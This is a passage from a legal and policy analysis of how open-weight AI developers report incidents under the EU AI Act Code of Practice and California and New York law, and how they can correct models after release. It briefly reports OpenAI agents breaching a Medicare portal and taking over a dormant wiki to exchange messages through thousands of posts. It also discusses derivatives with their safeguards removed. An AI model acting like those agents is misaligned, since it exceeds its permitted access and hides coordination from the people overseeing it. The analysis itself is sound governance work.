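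California and New York do not require a report either, because there has been no harm and the model has not deceived its developer. This is a serious gap, since the case may reveal more about catastrophic risk than the suicide or the fraud. However, both states' laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not keep claiming that the model gives no useful help with chemical weapons. In the EU, the AI Office expects providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively, beyond their duty to report serious incidents, and this would be an obvious case to report.

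In the fourth case, someone uploads a derivative that answers every dangerous request. A hundred people have downloaded it, but the developer has found no harm. None of the harms in the EU definition has occurred, and a person who changes their own copy of a public file has not breached anyone's security. In California and New York, even an unauthorized modification has to result in death or bodily injury before the developer must report it.

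The derivative may still affect the developer's other EU duties. Signatories to the Code must keep assessing their models' risks and update their reports to the AI Office on those risks. Under the Code, these assessments generally include versions of a model with few or no safeguards. A lawyer could argue that this means only the developer's own versions, because the Commission's guidelines treat changes by other people separately. But if the derivative shows that removing the safeguards is much easier than the developer told the AI Office, the developer's assessment of the original model is out of date and needs correcting.

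## Filing the report with incomplete facts

A developer usually has to file its first report before it knows exactly what happened, and waiting for certainty can cause problems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the news to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. OpenAI ran that agent itself, so it could expect to finish investigating, but a developer investigating a downloaded copy of its model may never get the missing facts.

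### What starts each clock

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Measure 9.3 of the *Code of Practice* sets deadlines in days for companies that have signed the Code. They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. If a developer reads about an attack on Monday and learns on Thursday that the attackers used its model, the deadlines run from Thursday.

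California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, but the law does not specify whether that means learning of the event or concluding that it meets the definition. New York's law is clearer. Its 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer that already had those facts could hardly restart the period by making a formal determination a week later, because the second trigger would then have no purpose.

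| Rule | Event | Deadline | Runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Code | Death | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
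| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk |

The Code's deadlines appear to be in calendar days, since Measure 9.3 uses "days", while Measure 7.7, which covers a different report, uses "business days". Signatories may file late in exceptional circumstances. Missing logs would be a weak excuse for an open-weight developer to file late, because they are a normal result of publishing the weights.

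The 24-hour disclosure goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. It applies only to critical safety incidents, so it is not a general duty to warn people in danger. Neither state has made clear whether this disclosure replaces the ordinary report, so a cautious developer would make both. According to Fischer and Presta, Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from the beginning of 2027, with essentially the same definition of an incident.

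### A ransomware attack on a hospital

In this invented example, criminals shut down a Belgian hospital's network on Monday 1 March 2027 with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to a hospital farther away, and she dies that evening. At 10:00 on Thursday 4 March, a security firm tells an open-weight developer that the attackers used a derivative of its model. The firm has a script that loads the derivative and a log showing that the derivative was connected to the hospital's network just before the files were locked, but it has no prompts or answers.

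The developer trained the original with 3×10^26 operations, released it in 2026 under a permissive licence and has signed the Code. The derivative is a light fine-tune, so the original developer probably still has to report. These are its deadlines, assuming that it also learns on Thursday morning that other patients remain in danger:

| Latest time | Filing | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March, 10:00 | 24-hour disclosure, California and New York | Only if this is a critical safety incident |
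| Saturday 6 March | EU initial report, for infrastructure | If the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| Sunday 7 March, 10:00 | New York report | Only if this is a critical safety incident |
| Tuesday 9 March | EU initial report, for a cybersecurity breach | If the term covers attacks on other people's networks |
| Sunday 14 March | EU initial report, for the death | On these facts |
| Friday 19 March | EU initial report, for other injuries or damage | If there were any |
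| Friday 19 March | California report | Only if this is a critical safety incident |

The EU report is due because the developer has good reason to suspect that its model indirectly led to a death. The log links the derivative to the attack, which caused the patient's ambulance to be diverted. The developer does not yet know what the model contributed. The model may have written the code that locked the files or only helped the criminals find their way around the network, but the Code does not require certainty about this before the initial report.

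One report can cover all the harms, so the developer should meet the earliest deadline that applies. The Saturday deadline depends on whether the hospital can restore its records from backups, and that may still be unknown two days after the firm's call. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems recommends an initial report in that situation, so the developer should aim to file by Saturday.

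The state reports are probably not due, because the attack fits none of the four categories. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, the criminals controlled the model, the model did not deceive its developer, and the permissive licence authorised the fine-tuning. If the criminals had removed safeguards that the licence protected, a cautious developer would meet the state deadlines as well.

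The Code's timing works badly if a victim dies after the reporting deadline. If the patient had survived until 20 March, the ten days from when the developer became aware of its model's involvement would have ended six days before her death. The sensible course would be to add the death promptly to the report already filed.

### The EU report, field by field

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. That list, in Measure 9.2, has nine items. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the last two can follow as the information becomes available.

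| Item | Can an open-weight developer supply it? | Entry in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Usually, at least approximately | Files locked on 1 March. The break-in may have begun earlier, and the network is still down |
| 2. Harm and victims | Partly, from the hospital or the press | One death, with other patients possibly affected |
| 3. Chain of events | Partly | Break-in, locked files, diverted ambulance, death. How the attackers got in is unknown |
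| 4. Model involved | Usually the parent, sometimes the exact derivative | The release, the derivative's name and the evidence for the match |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Yes, as a description of what others hold | The firm's script and log, and whether the developer has seen them or only a summary |
| 6. Developer's response | Yes | Each step taken or planned, with its date |
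| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Yes | Ask the Belgian police to look for prompts and outputs on any equipment they seize |
| 8. Root cause, with the inputs and outputs | Rarely | No prompts or outputs. Tests of the release and the derivative are under way |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | Partly | Similar attempts on the developer's own service, and earlier complaints about the derivative |

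The template seems not to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, judging by act legal's remark that one would expect it to. The Commission's draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has boxes for the type of report and for the date when the company became aware that the incident was reportable. A model developer can put both facts at the top of its own report. The date matters particularly for an open-weight model, because the developer may not hear that its model was involved until weeks after the attack, and without the date a report filed on time may look late.

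Signatories have to provide the nine items only "to the best of their knowledge", and must record in the report any information they do not yet have. The developer often never gets this information for a downloaded copy, although the word "yet" suggests it will, and the final report is supposed to cover everything in Measure 9.2. The best reading is that "to the best of their knowledge" also applies to the final report, so that report can be complete with permanent gaps. The developer must still investigate the causes and effects, so it can't simply leave the root cause blank.

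"Unknown" is a poor entry for a gap because it doesn't show whether the developer asked anyone. For item 8, the developer would do better to explain that the derivative ran on the attackers' machines, that the security firm found no prompts, and that the developer wrote to the Belgian police on 5 March and is waiting for an answer. The developer can then give the answer in the next report or record that none came.

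Tests can supply some of the missing facts. Item 8 also covers any circumvention of the model's safeguards, and the developer can investigate that without the criminals' prompts by comparing the derivative model with the released one. The report should present the result as a reconstruction.

Evidence held by other people can disappear while the developer is still deciding what to write. According to act legal's summary, the Commission considers such information often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. An inference provider may delete its logs after a few weeks, so on the first day the developer should ask everyone who might hold evidence to preserve it. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that lawmakers specify what data frontier developers must keep. That would help with hosted models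 but do little for a derivative on a criminal's machine, because the developer never has the data.

The developer knows what it has done in response to the incident, so it has no excuse for being vague about it. In TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said of an OpenAI filing that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan. An entry saying that the developer asked Hugging Face on 5 March to remove a named derivative would meet that standard, but one saying that it "is working with partners" would not. The developer should also not write that it has withdrawn the derivative if it only got one page taken down.

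In item 2, the developer must redact whatever other EU law requires, which will normally include the patient's name. The AI Office can assess the incident without the name.

### The shorter state reports

California and New York both ask for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

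Neither list includes prompts, outputs, a root cause or corrective measures. Neither has a separate item for the model's name, although a useful description would include it. The answer about internal use is normally no for a downloaded copy.

The second item is the hardest for an open-weight developer because it requires a legal argument as well as facts. A developer reporting the hospital attack would have to explain why a fine-tune by strangers might count as an unauthorized modification. It can say that this is uncertain and that it is reporting in case the literal reading is correct.

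When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She made her signature conditional on an agreement with lawmakers to amend the act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She reportedly also wrote in the memorandum that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge.

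That sentence would have suited open-weight developers, but it is not in the reporting section of S. 8828. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, Hochul signed S. 8828 on 27 March 2026, so developers should follow the bill's wording rather than the memorandum's.

The omission makes little difference for now. The four items don't prevent a developer from saying what it doesn't know, and the "short and plain statement" is a natural place to say it. The omission could matter more later, because the New York State Senate text lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident. If the office asked for root causes, developers could cite the memorandum as a reason to accept reports that admit gaps.

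The enacted text includes a provision that nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. The provision mentions only large developers. In the hospital case, such a developer could point to the criminals and whoever made the derivative. This may help it in a dispute over blame, but it does not excuse it from reporting an incident that meets the definition.

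### Updates, records and confidentiality

While an incident is unresolved, signatories to the Code must file an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one. If the developer in the example files the initial report on 6 March, the next two are due by 3 April and 1 May. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. If the incident is resolved on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June, and the intermediate report due on 1 May is no longer required.

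If the same gang attacks a second hospital on 15 March, the developer may cover both attacks in one series of reports, because Measure 9.3 allows this for similar incidents within the reporting timelines. The first attack's deadlines still apply. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its initial report may amend it but does not have to.

The Code's five-year retention period runs from the date of the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. The developer must therefore keep a note of the security firm's call on 4 March 2027 until at least 4 March 2032, and a final report dated 19 June 2027 until at least 19 June 2032. The simplest method is to keep the whole file for five years after the date of the last document, unless data protection law requires the developer to delete something sooner. Neither state's reporting section sets a retention period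 for incident records.

An incident can also require signatories to update their Model Report, which they give the AI Office before releasing a model to explain why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that an event has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one, so an attack using a rival's open-weight model may require an update.

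In the hospital case, if the developer had argued in the Model Report that the model would give ransomware gangs little help even without its refusals, evidence that the model was central to the attack would undermine that argument. If the developer had instead allowed for such attacks and explained why the remaining risk was acceptable, one attack might not change the report's conclusion.

The developer must finish the update within a reasonable time and include a log of what changed and why. It must then give the AI Office access to it within five business days of approving it internally. If the developer approves an update on Monday 12 April, the AI Office must have access by Monday 19 April. Because the period starts only at approval, a slow approval committee can delay the update without missing the five-day deadline, though a long enough delay would no longer be reasonable.

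Reports to California and New York are exempt from those states' public records laws, but officials can still pass them on. According to the text on Counsel Stack, California may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must strongly consider risks such as exposing trade secrets. New York's office may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

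Confidentiality helps a developer be candid, but it also means that filing a report does not warn other hospitals. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Any warning to users and makers of derivatives has to come from the developer.

### When an incident is resolved

The hospital may be working normally by April while the derivative is still on hundreds of computers. The *Code of Practice* treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" allow for harm that cannot be rectified, such as a death, but they do not clearly apply to the duty to mitigate the remaining risk.

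On a strict reading, the incident stays unresolved as long as criminals can use the same derivative in the same way. The developer would have to file 13 intermediate reports a year, perhaps indefinitely, and most would contain nothing new. The final report would never be due, so the developer would never face a deadline for a full root cause analysis.

A better reading is that the incident is resolved when the developer has adopted the measures reasonably available to it and assessed the remaining risk. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, and the definition does not mention recovering copies. A developer could abuse this reading by deleting one download page, declaring the incident resolved and filing no further updates. The AI Office can guard against that by checking what the final report says about where the derivative is still available, whether it still works, and what the developer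 tried without success. A later attack with the same derivative would be a new incident with new deadlines.

### What companies have filed

No filing about a downloaded copy of an open-weight model is publicly known. The public EU filings all concern OpenAI agents that the company ran itself. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation.

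Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a second incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages through about 18,000 posts. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* states that the company did not report the incident. TNW's account is better supported because it relies on a named official's confirmation. In a third case, involving the software registry RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal incident report.

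California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not reach the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI. The state's records are confidential, so companies may have filed other reports without the public knowing. From 1 January 2027, the state must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary will be anonymised and may not show whether any involved an open-weight model.

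## Corrective measures that still work after release

The corrective measures that a developer reports under Article 55 of the AI Act are harder to carry out once the weights are public, because most of them depend on the cooperation of people who hold copies. A clinic whose chatbot recommends wrong doses will welcome a repaired version, but a ransomware gang will keep the version that helps with its attacks.

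The table groups the measures by what they reach. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Reaches | Measures | Who must cooperate | Speed | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New downloads | Delete or gate the official copy, ask platforms to remove mirrors | Nobody for the official copy, each platform for mirrors | Minutes for the official copy, days or weeks for mirrors | Every copy already downloaded |
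| Derivatives | Takedown requests, licence enforcement | The platform or the uploader, sometimes a court | Days for a request, years for a lawsuit | Private and unlabelled derivatives |
| Hosted use | Filter, replace or drop the model | Each inference provider | Hours or days | Local copies, providers that refuse |
| Existing users | Corrected version, security advisory, separate safety filter | Modifiers and everyone who runs a copy | Weeks or months | People who never hear of the fix or do not want it |
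| Potential victims | Warnings, indicators of attack, patches | Security agencies, software makers, the people at risk | Hours for a warning, weeks or longer for patches | People who do not act, harms that no patch prevents |
| Future models | Changed training, withheld release | Nobody else | Months | Every copy of the existing model |

### New downloads

Deleting the official copy is the simplest measure because the developer can do it alone, but it has a poor record of keeping a model out of circulation.

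Microsoft announced the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours because of a missed test, not a reported injury. The next day, its researchers apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to Android Authority. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it to both platforms again.

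In August 2024 the AI company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, about two years after its release. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. One of them, David Thiel, was calling for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce images of child abuse, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, so the harm may not have prompted it.

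Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also reappeared. In the Hugging Face forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who could no longer download the model asked for help, and someone replied with the address of a repository holding the same content. Another user, ZXC172, created *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* because Runway had taken down the original page. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) lists Civitai, a platform for image models, among the other sites that had been hosting the model.

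A more recent withdrawal did follow actual misuse. On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into long recordings of realistic speech. Ten days later it deleted the larger version of the model and the code for running it, according to a volunteer's backup page, *VibeVoice* (2025). On 5 September Microsoft said that it had found people using the tool in ways it had not intended, and that it would keep the repository disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could not meet that condition for copies that other people already had. Microsoft's own *VibeVoice* (2025) page now omits the condition and reports only the removal of the code.

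The withdrawal was also partial. The online demonstration is disabled, but Microsoft's page still links to the weights of the smaller version. Removing the code makes weights harder to run, but the volunteer's backup of the code is only about 80 kB. The larger model also survived in mirrors. The uploader of one, *vibevoice-models*, traces it to a copy that another user made just before Microsoft removed the original, and argues that the permissive MIT licence still covers the released weights.

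In these three cases, copies reappeared whether the model had been online for a few hours, ten days or two years. But all three models attracted a lot of attention. Journalists are unlikely to write about an obscure model that is deleted and never uploaded again, so the known cases probably make deletion look less effective than it is. Deleting even a popular model makes it harder to find and stops software from fetching it automatically from the official address.

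Deleting a model also removes its documentation and any warnings, so people who find a mirror may never see them. A developer can avoid this by deleting the weights but keeping the page, with a notice explaining what is wrong. The developer should also keep a private copy of the weights and the published hashes, because investigators will need them to identify the model in later incidents.

After an incident, a developer could gate the download so that people have to accept conditions first. The Hugging Face page for the Swiss model family Apertus records each person's assent to an acceptable-use policy before the download, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). If the gate also collected contact details, the developer could use them to warn people about the next incident. However, a person with bad intentions can still accept the conditions, and anyone who downloads from a mirror never sees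 them.

To get mirrors removed, the developer has to ask the platforms that host them. A hash can easily prove that a mirror is an exact copy, but the platform still needs a reason to delete it. When Stability AI, which had funded Stable Diffusion 1.5, asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's release as a leak of its intellectual property, the platform flagged the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI then withdrew its request, according to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*. A developer that has released a model under a permissive licence has an even weaker ownership claim, because the licence lets anyone make copies. It would do better to rely on the platform's own rules against harmful content.

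### Derivatives

A takedown request for a derivative needs more evidence than one for an exact copy. The developer has to show that the file descends from its model, which it can often do by comparing weights, and that the derivative breaks a rule. The platform then decides how to apply the rule. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how a Hugging Face co-founder removed one such model, citing the terms of a separate piece of software and the platform's ban on impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

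Removing derivatives from one site can also move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai announced, under pressure from payment companies, that it would ban models made to imitate real people, and it gave the original uploaders short notice before removing them. Users organised an archiving effort on Discord, and over 5,000 of the models ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The advance notice was considerate towards the uploaders but also gave people time to make copies. A developer that wants to remove a dangerous derivative should ask all the main platforms at about the same time, before announcing anything.

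The developer also has to ask for the removal of repackaged copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that when a derivative has had its safeguards removed, other accounts repackage it an average of 2.4 times, so deleting the original page leaves most copies available. A few groups do much of the converting and compressing on Hugging Face, so a developer that persuades three or four of them to stop distributing a derivative, or to replace it with a corrected one, may reach more users than by writing to hundreds of small accounts.

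A developer can also appeal to the licence, provided it restricts how people use the model. Apache 2.0 contains no such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the licence grants broad rights unconditionally, does not require recipients to accept it, and lists all the conditions on redistribution, leaving no room for limits on use. This is a weakness of the Apertus arrangement, because a person who downloads the model through the gate has accepted the acceptable-use policy, but someone who receives a copy from that person has only the Apache licence and may never have seen the policy.

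Even a clear prohibition in a licence can be hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A developer can sue a company with an address and assets, but it has little hope of enforcing a licence against an anonymous account or a foreign army.

### How restrictions get lost

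To enforce a licence, a developer also needs the people who use derivative models to know about its restrictions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often that information survives. They collected data on 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and reconstructed 1,033,781 links between models and their derivatives. They then used software to classify whether each model's licence restricted harmful uses. In a sample of 200 licences that people also checked, 96% of those the software flagged as restrictive were restrictive, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones.

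The researchers started from 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. A fine-tuned version is one step from the original, and a compressed copy of that version is two. The share of descendants that still showed the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. At exactly that rate, 59% would show them after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

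Xu and colleagues also counted the descendants for which public information was sufficient to determine which restrictions applied. This is a different measure, because a model that clearly declares a permissive licence can pass it. The share was 38% after one step, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, and fell to 26% at the sixth step and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because at least 80% of models there lack sufficient evidence. Most failures came from missing licence information, though contradictory information became more common further from the original model.

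Merging adds to the problem. Makers of merged models chose a more permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when the parents included both restricted and unrestricted models, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

Licence restrictions can survive when people build on each other's work. For comparison, the researchers looked at Python packages that depend on others with strict licences. Restrictions weakened over the first two steps and then held fairly steady. Packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, but a model's maker has to restate the restrictions by hand each time.

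Xu and colleagues simulated how hosting platforms could improve this. Filling in missing licences from the parent model did not move the horizon until the platform applied the rule to at least half of the affected models. Many families have no ancestor with a stated licence, so there is nothing to copy. Requiring every model to declare a licence, and treating the model as restricted if nobody knew the original terms, worked better. At 75% enforcement, the average horizon moved from seven steps to almost twenty, although individual runs ranged from eight to more than thirty.

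The study covers one platform at one time and leaves out repositories with restricted access, so it does not show whether gated downloads preserve restrictions any better. It also measures only what people can see, and a legal restriction still applies when someone leaves it off a web page. A developer that can prove a derivative's ancestry by comparing weights may still have a case, but it should attach the original licence to its request because the platform probably cannot find it on the derivative's page. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences in AI supply chains, similarly advises owners who need others to comply to use contracts or gated access as well as a licence.

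### Hosted use

Inference providers can correct a model they host much as its original developer could if the developer hosted it. A provider that agrees to help can put a filter in front of the model, replace it with a corrected version or stop offering it. The change takes effect for all of the provider's customers at once, and they cannot undo it.

The best choice depends on the fault. A filter is the quickest and suits a narrow problem, such as requests that produce malware, but it will miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. A corrected version is better for a fault that appears in ordinary use, such as giving wrong drug doses, but the provider needs time to test it, and customers may have built products around the old version. Dropping the model is the most thorough, but customers may move to a provider that still offers it.

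When a developer deletes its official copy of a model, inference providers can keep serving their own. OctoAI was already serving WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* still invited readers to try the model, and offered the company's own test results in place of those missing from Microsoft's release. The service listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone searching for WizardLM-2 by name could have missed it. A developer therefore has to ask providers which weights they run under each name, ideally with a hash to identify them.

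An old page may still offer a model that the provider no longer serves. DeepInfra's undated page *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers the model that Runway removed from Hugging Face, but the page does not prove that the service still works. A developer should therefore send a test request before reporting that a provider has kept or dropped a faulty version.

A platform that both runs models and offers them for download may apply a corrective measure to only one of these services. Civitai announced that its image generator would stop offering several Stability AI models and 563 derivatives on 30 July, but that people could still download the derivatives. Anyone with a suitable computer could keep using them.

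Providers have no general duty to do what the developer asks, and a permissive licence gives the developer no leverage. A request is more likely to succeed if it identifies the affected file, describes the fault and the evidence, and includes a test the provider can run before and after the change. Large providers with business customers may act quickly because they have a reputation to protect. A provider that advertises a lack of restrictions may treat the request as a reason to keep the model.

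### Existing users

Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer cannot guarantee that people who run their own copies of a model will install a correction. Companies that build on the faulty model inherit its flaws until they install the correction.

Many users never deal with the developer. In the insurer's help window described earlier, a consultancy fine-tuned the model, a volunteer compressed the result and an inference provider runs it. The developer can publish corrected weights in a day, but the consultancy then has to fine-tune them again and check the results, the volunteer has to compress the new version, and the provider has to install it. The correction reaches users only if all three act. If each does so 80% of the time, and their decisions are independent, it reaches only 51% of such users (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

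Some users have good reasons to delay installing a corrected version. A hospital may need weeks to test it, and a correction for one fault can introduce another or make the model worse at the hospital's main task. Other users may not know that an update exists. If the developer replaces the old file at the same address, software that always fetches the latest file will get the corrected version, but software set to a fixed version will not. The developer should give the replacement its own version number and publish the hashes of both versions, so that people investigating a later incident can tell which one was involved.

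A security advisory can reach people who would never notice a new file. It is a public notice, of the kind that software companies issue for security flaws, and for a model it should cover:

- the affected versions and their hashes, with any derivatives known to share the fault;
- the conditions under which the fault appears, and a safe way to test for it;
- what users can do immediately, even if no corrected version exists;
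- how to report harm, and when the developer will next update the notice.

In the earlier example of a clinic's chatbot, compressing the model caused most of the dangerous answers. An advisory could tell clinics to replace the compressed file with the uncompressed model, which would remove most of the danger before any retraining. The developer should ask the volunteer who made the compressed file to put the warning on its page, because clinics got the file there.

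The drawback is that when an advisory describes a flaw that makes a model help with malware, criminals can learn from it which version to keep. The developer can reduce this risk by warning inference providers and large users first, and by leaving out the exact prompts that trigger the flaw. If a flaw harms only the person using the model, such as by giving them the wrong dose of a drug, the developer has little reason to delay the advisory or withhold detail.

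A separate safety filter, sometimes called a guard model, checks requests before they reach the main model and answers before they reach the user. A company can add a filter to its own fine-tuned model, whereas switching to a corrected version of the model would mean repeating the fine-tuning. Anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off, but Tse and colleagues still recommend filters because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other companies a starting point for their own safeguards. A filter released after an incident can protect a school's pupils from a dangerous answer, because the school controls the software and wants the filter, but it would not stop a ransomware gang from misusing its own copy of the model.

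### Potential victims

Measures that protect potential victims work without the cooperation of anyone who holds a copy of the model. If a gang exploits a flaw in hospital software, fixing the flaw stops that attack whether the gang uses the original model, a private derivative or no AI at all. When people deliberately misuse copies that nobody can find, these are often the only measures with a direct effect.

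The quickest measure is a warning. After the Belgian hospital attack in the earlier example, the developer could tell the national cybersecurity agency what its tests of the derivative have shown, and the agency could alert other hospitals the same day. A useful warning includes indicators that defenders can search for, such as the hashes of malicious files, the addresses of the attackers' servers or commands that the derivative tends to produce. The security firm probably has most of these, and the developer can add what it learns by running the derivative in isolation. Indicators go out of date quickly, since attackers can change servers and rewrite malware, using the model if necessary.

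A patch to the vulnerable software lasts longer. Like a corrected model, it depends on other people acting, because the software's maker has to write it and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. But these people are the ones in danger, so they have a much stronger reason to act. The developer can help by using its own model to look for similar flaws in widely used software and reporting them privately to the makers. Open weights also help defenders, who can adapt a model and run it on their own systems, a benefit that Tse and colleagues emphasise.

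Other harms need other defences, some of which are much less developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists screening orders for synthetic DNA as one way to reduce biological risks, and describes the response to cyberattacks as relatively mature. It considers tools for detecting AI-generated content to be at an early stage, and finds little concrete evidence that most protective measures work against harm involving AI. A bank can warn customers about cloned voices and require a second check before large transfers, but people's trust in a familiar voice can't be fixed like a software flaw. None of these measures would have much effect on a companion app that encourages a lonely user to harm himself.

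### Future models

A developer can also respond to an incident in its next model by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, strengthening the safeguards, leaving out a risky feature or not publishing the weights. The developer needs nobody's permission to do this, but the new model may be months away and won't change existing copies of the old one.

After withdrawing VibeVoice-TTS, Microsoft made it harder for users to supply their own voices in a later model. VibeVoice-Realtime, released in December 2025, came with voices in a processed form, and anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. Microsoft (2025) said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and make the speech start faster. People who wanted to copy a particular person's voice could still use the earlier model.

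Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model's abilities could be used for harm as well as good. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present this as an example of choosing the right kind of release. Z.ai could have withdrawn the model completely during the earlier stages, but not after it published the weights.

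A better successor can reduce the use of a faulty model even if the old one stays available, since most people move to a newer model when it works better. The archived copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 carries a note that the model is several generations out of date. Replacement is slow and works least well on people who value the fault. If the old model will write malware and the new one won't, some users have a reason to stay with the old one, at least until someone removes the new one's safeguards.

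### A model found too dangerous after release

Correction is hardest when a model should never have been published. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk, and say developers should not release those in the red zone. If a model moves into the red zone after release, the developer cannot reverse the release, so they advise a shift to "ecosystem-level responses". They think the main remaining control lies with hosting platforms and the companies that deploy the model, which can check who their customers are and monitor use. They also suggest that developers share early warnings and coordinate their responses to incidents.

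The advice is sound but leaves out the order in which to act. If the developer deletes its official copy first, the news may prompt thousands of people to download the model from a mirror while inference providers are still serving it. The developer would do better to start by privately calling the largest inference providers, the main hosting platforms, the groups that convert the most models and the agencies that can protect potential victims. They could agree on a time to restrict access everywhere. The developer would publish its advisory at the same time, with a corrected version or a filter if it had one.

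The more people the developer tells in advance, the more likely the news is to leak, but keeping quiet leaves other users exposed. If an attack is under way, the developer should tell the people in danger immediately, even if that gives others time to copy the model. The preparation should take hours or a few days and does not postpone any reporting deadline.

Coordinated removal of a model's weights is more useful in the first days after release, before volunteers have made many derivatives and criminals have noticed what the model can do. Developers may disagree about whether it is worth the trouble when the worst users already have copies. After a year, most of the effort should probably go to working with inference providers and protecting potential victims. Authorities may be able to compel some of these steps, but a developer that waits for an order loses the time when the steps are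 most effective.

### How much use the measures reach

A simple calculation helps to show what a developer can achieve through inference providers. If 70% of a model's use runs through them and they correct 90% of that use, the uncorrected share is

1 − (0.70 × 0.90) = 0.37, or 37%.

Of those 37 percentage points, 7 come from providers that did not act and 30 from local copies. The calculation assumes that nobody has updated a local copy yet. The results change considerably with the assumptions:

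| Use through providers | Hosted use corrected | Local use corrected | Use left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 70% | 90% | 25% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 0% | 73% |

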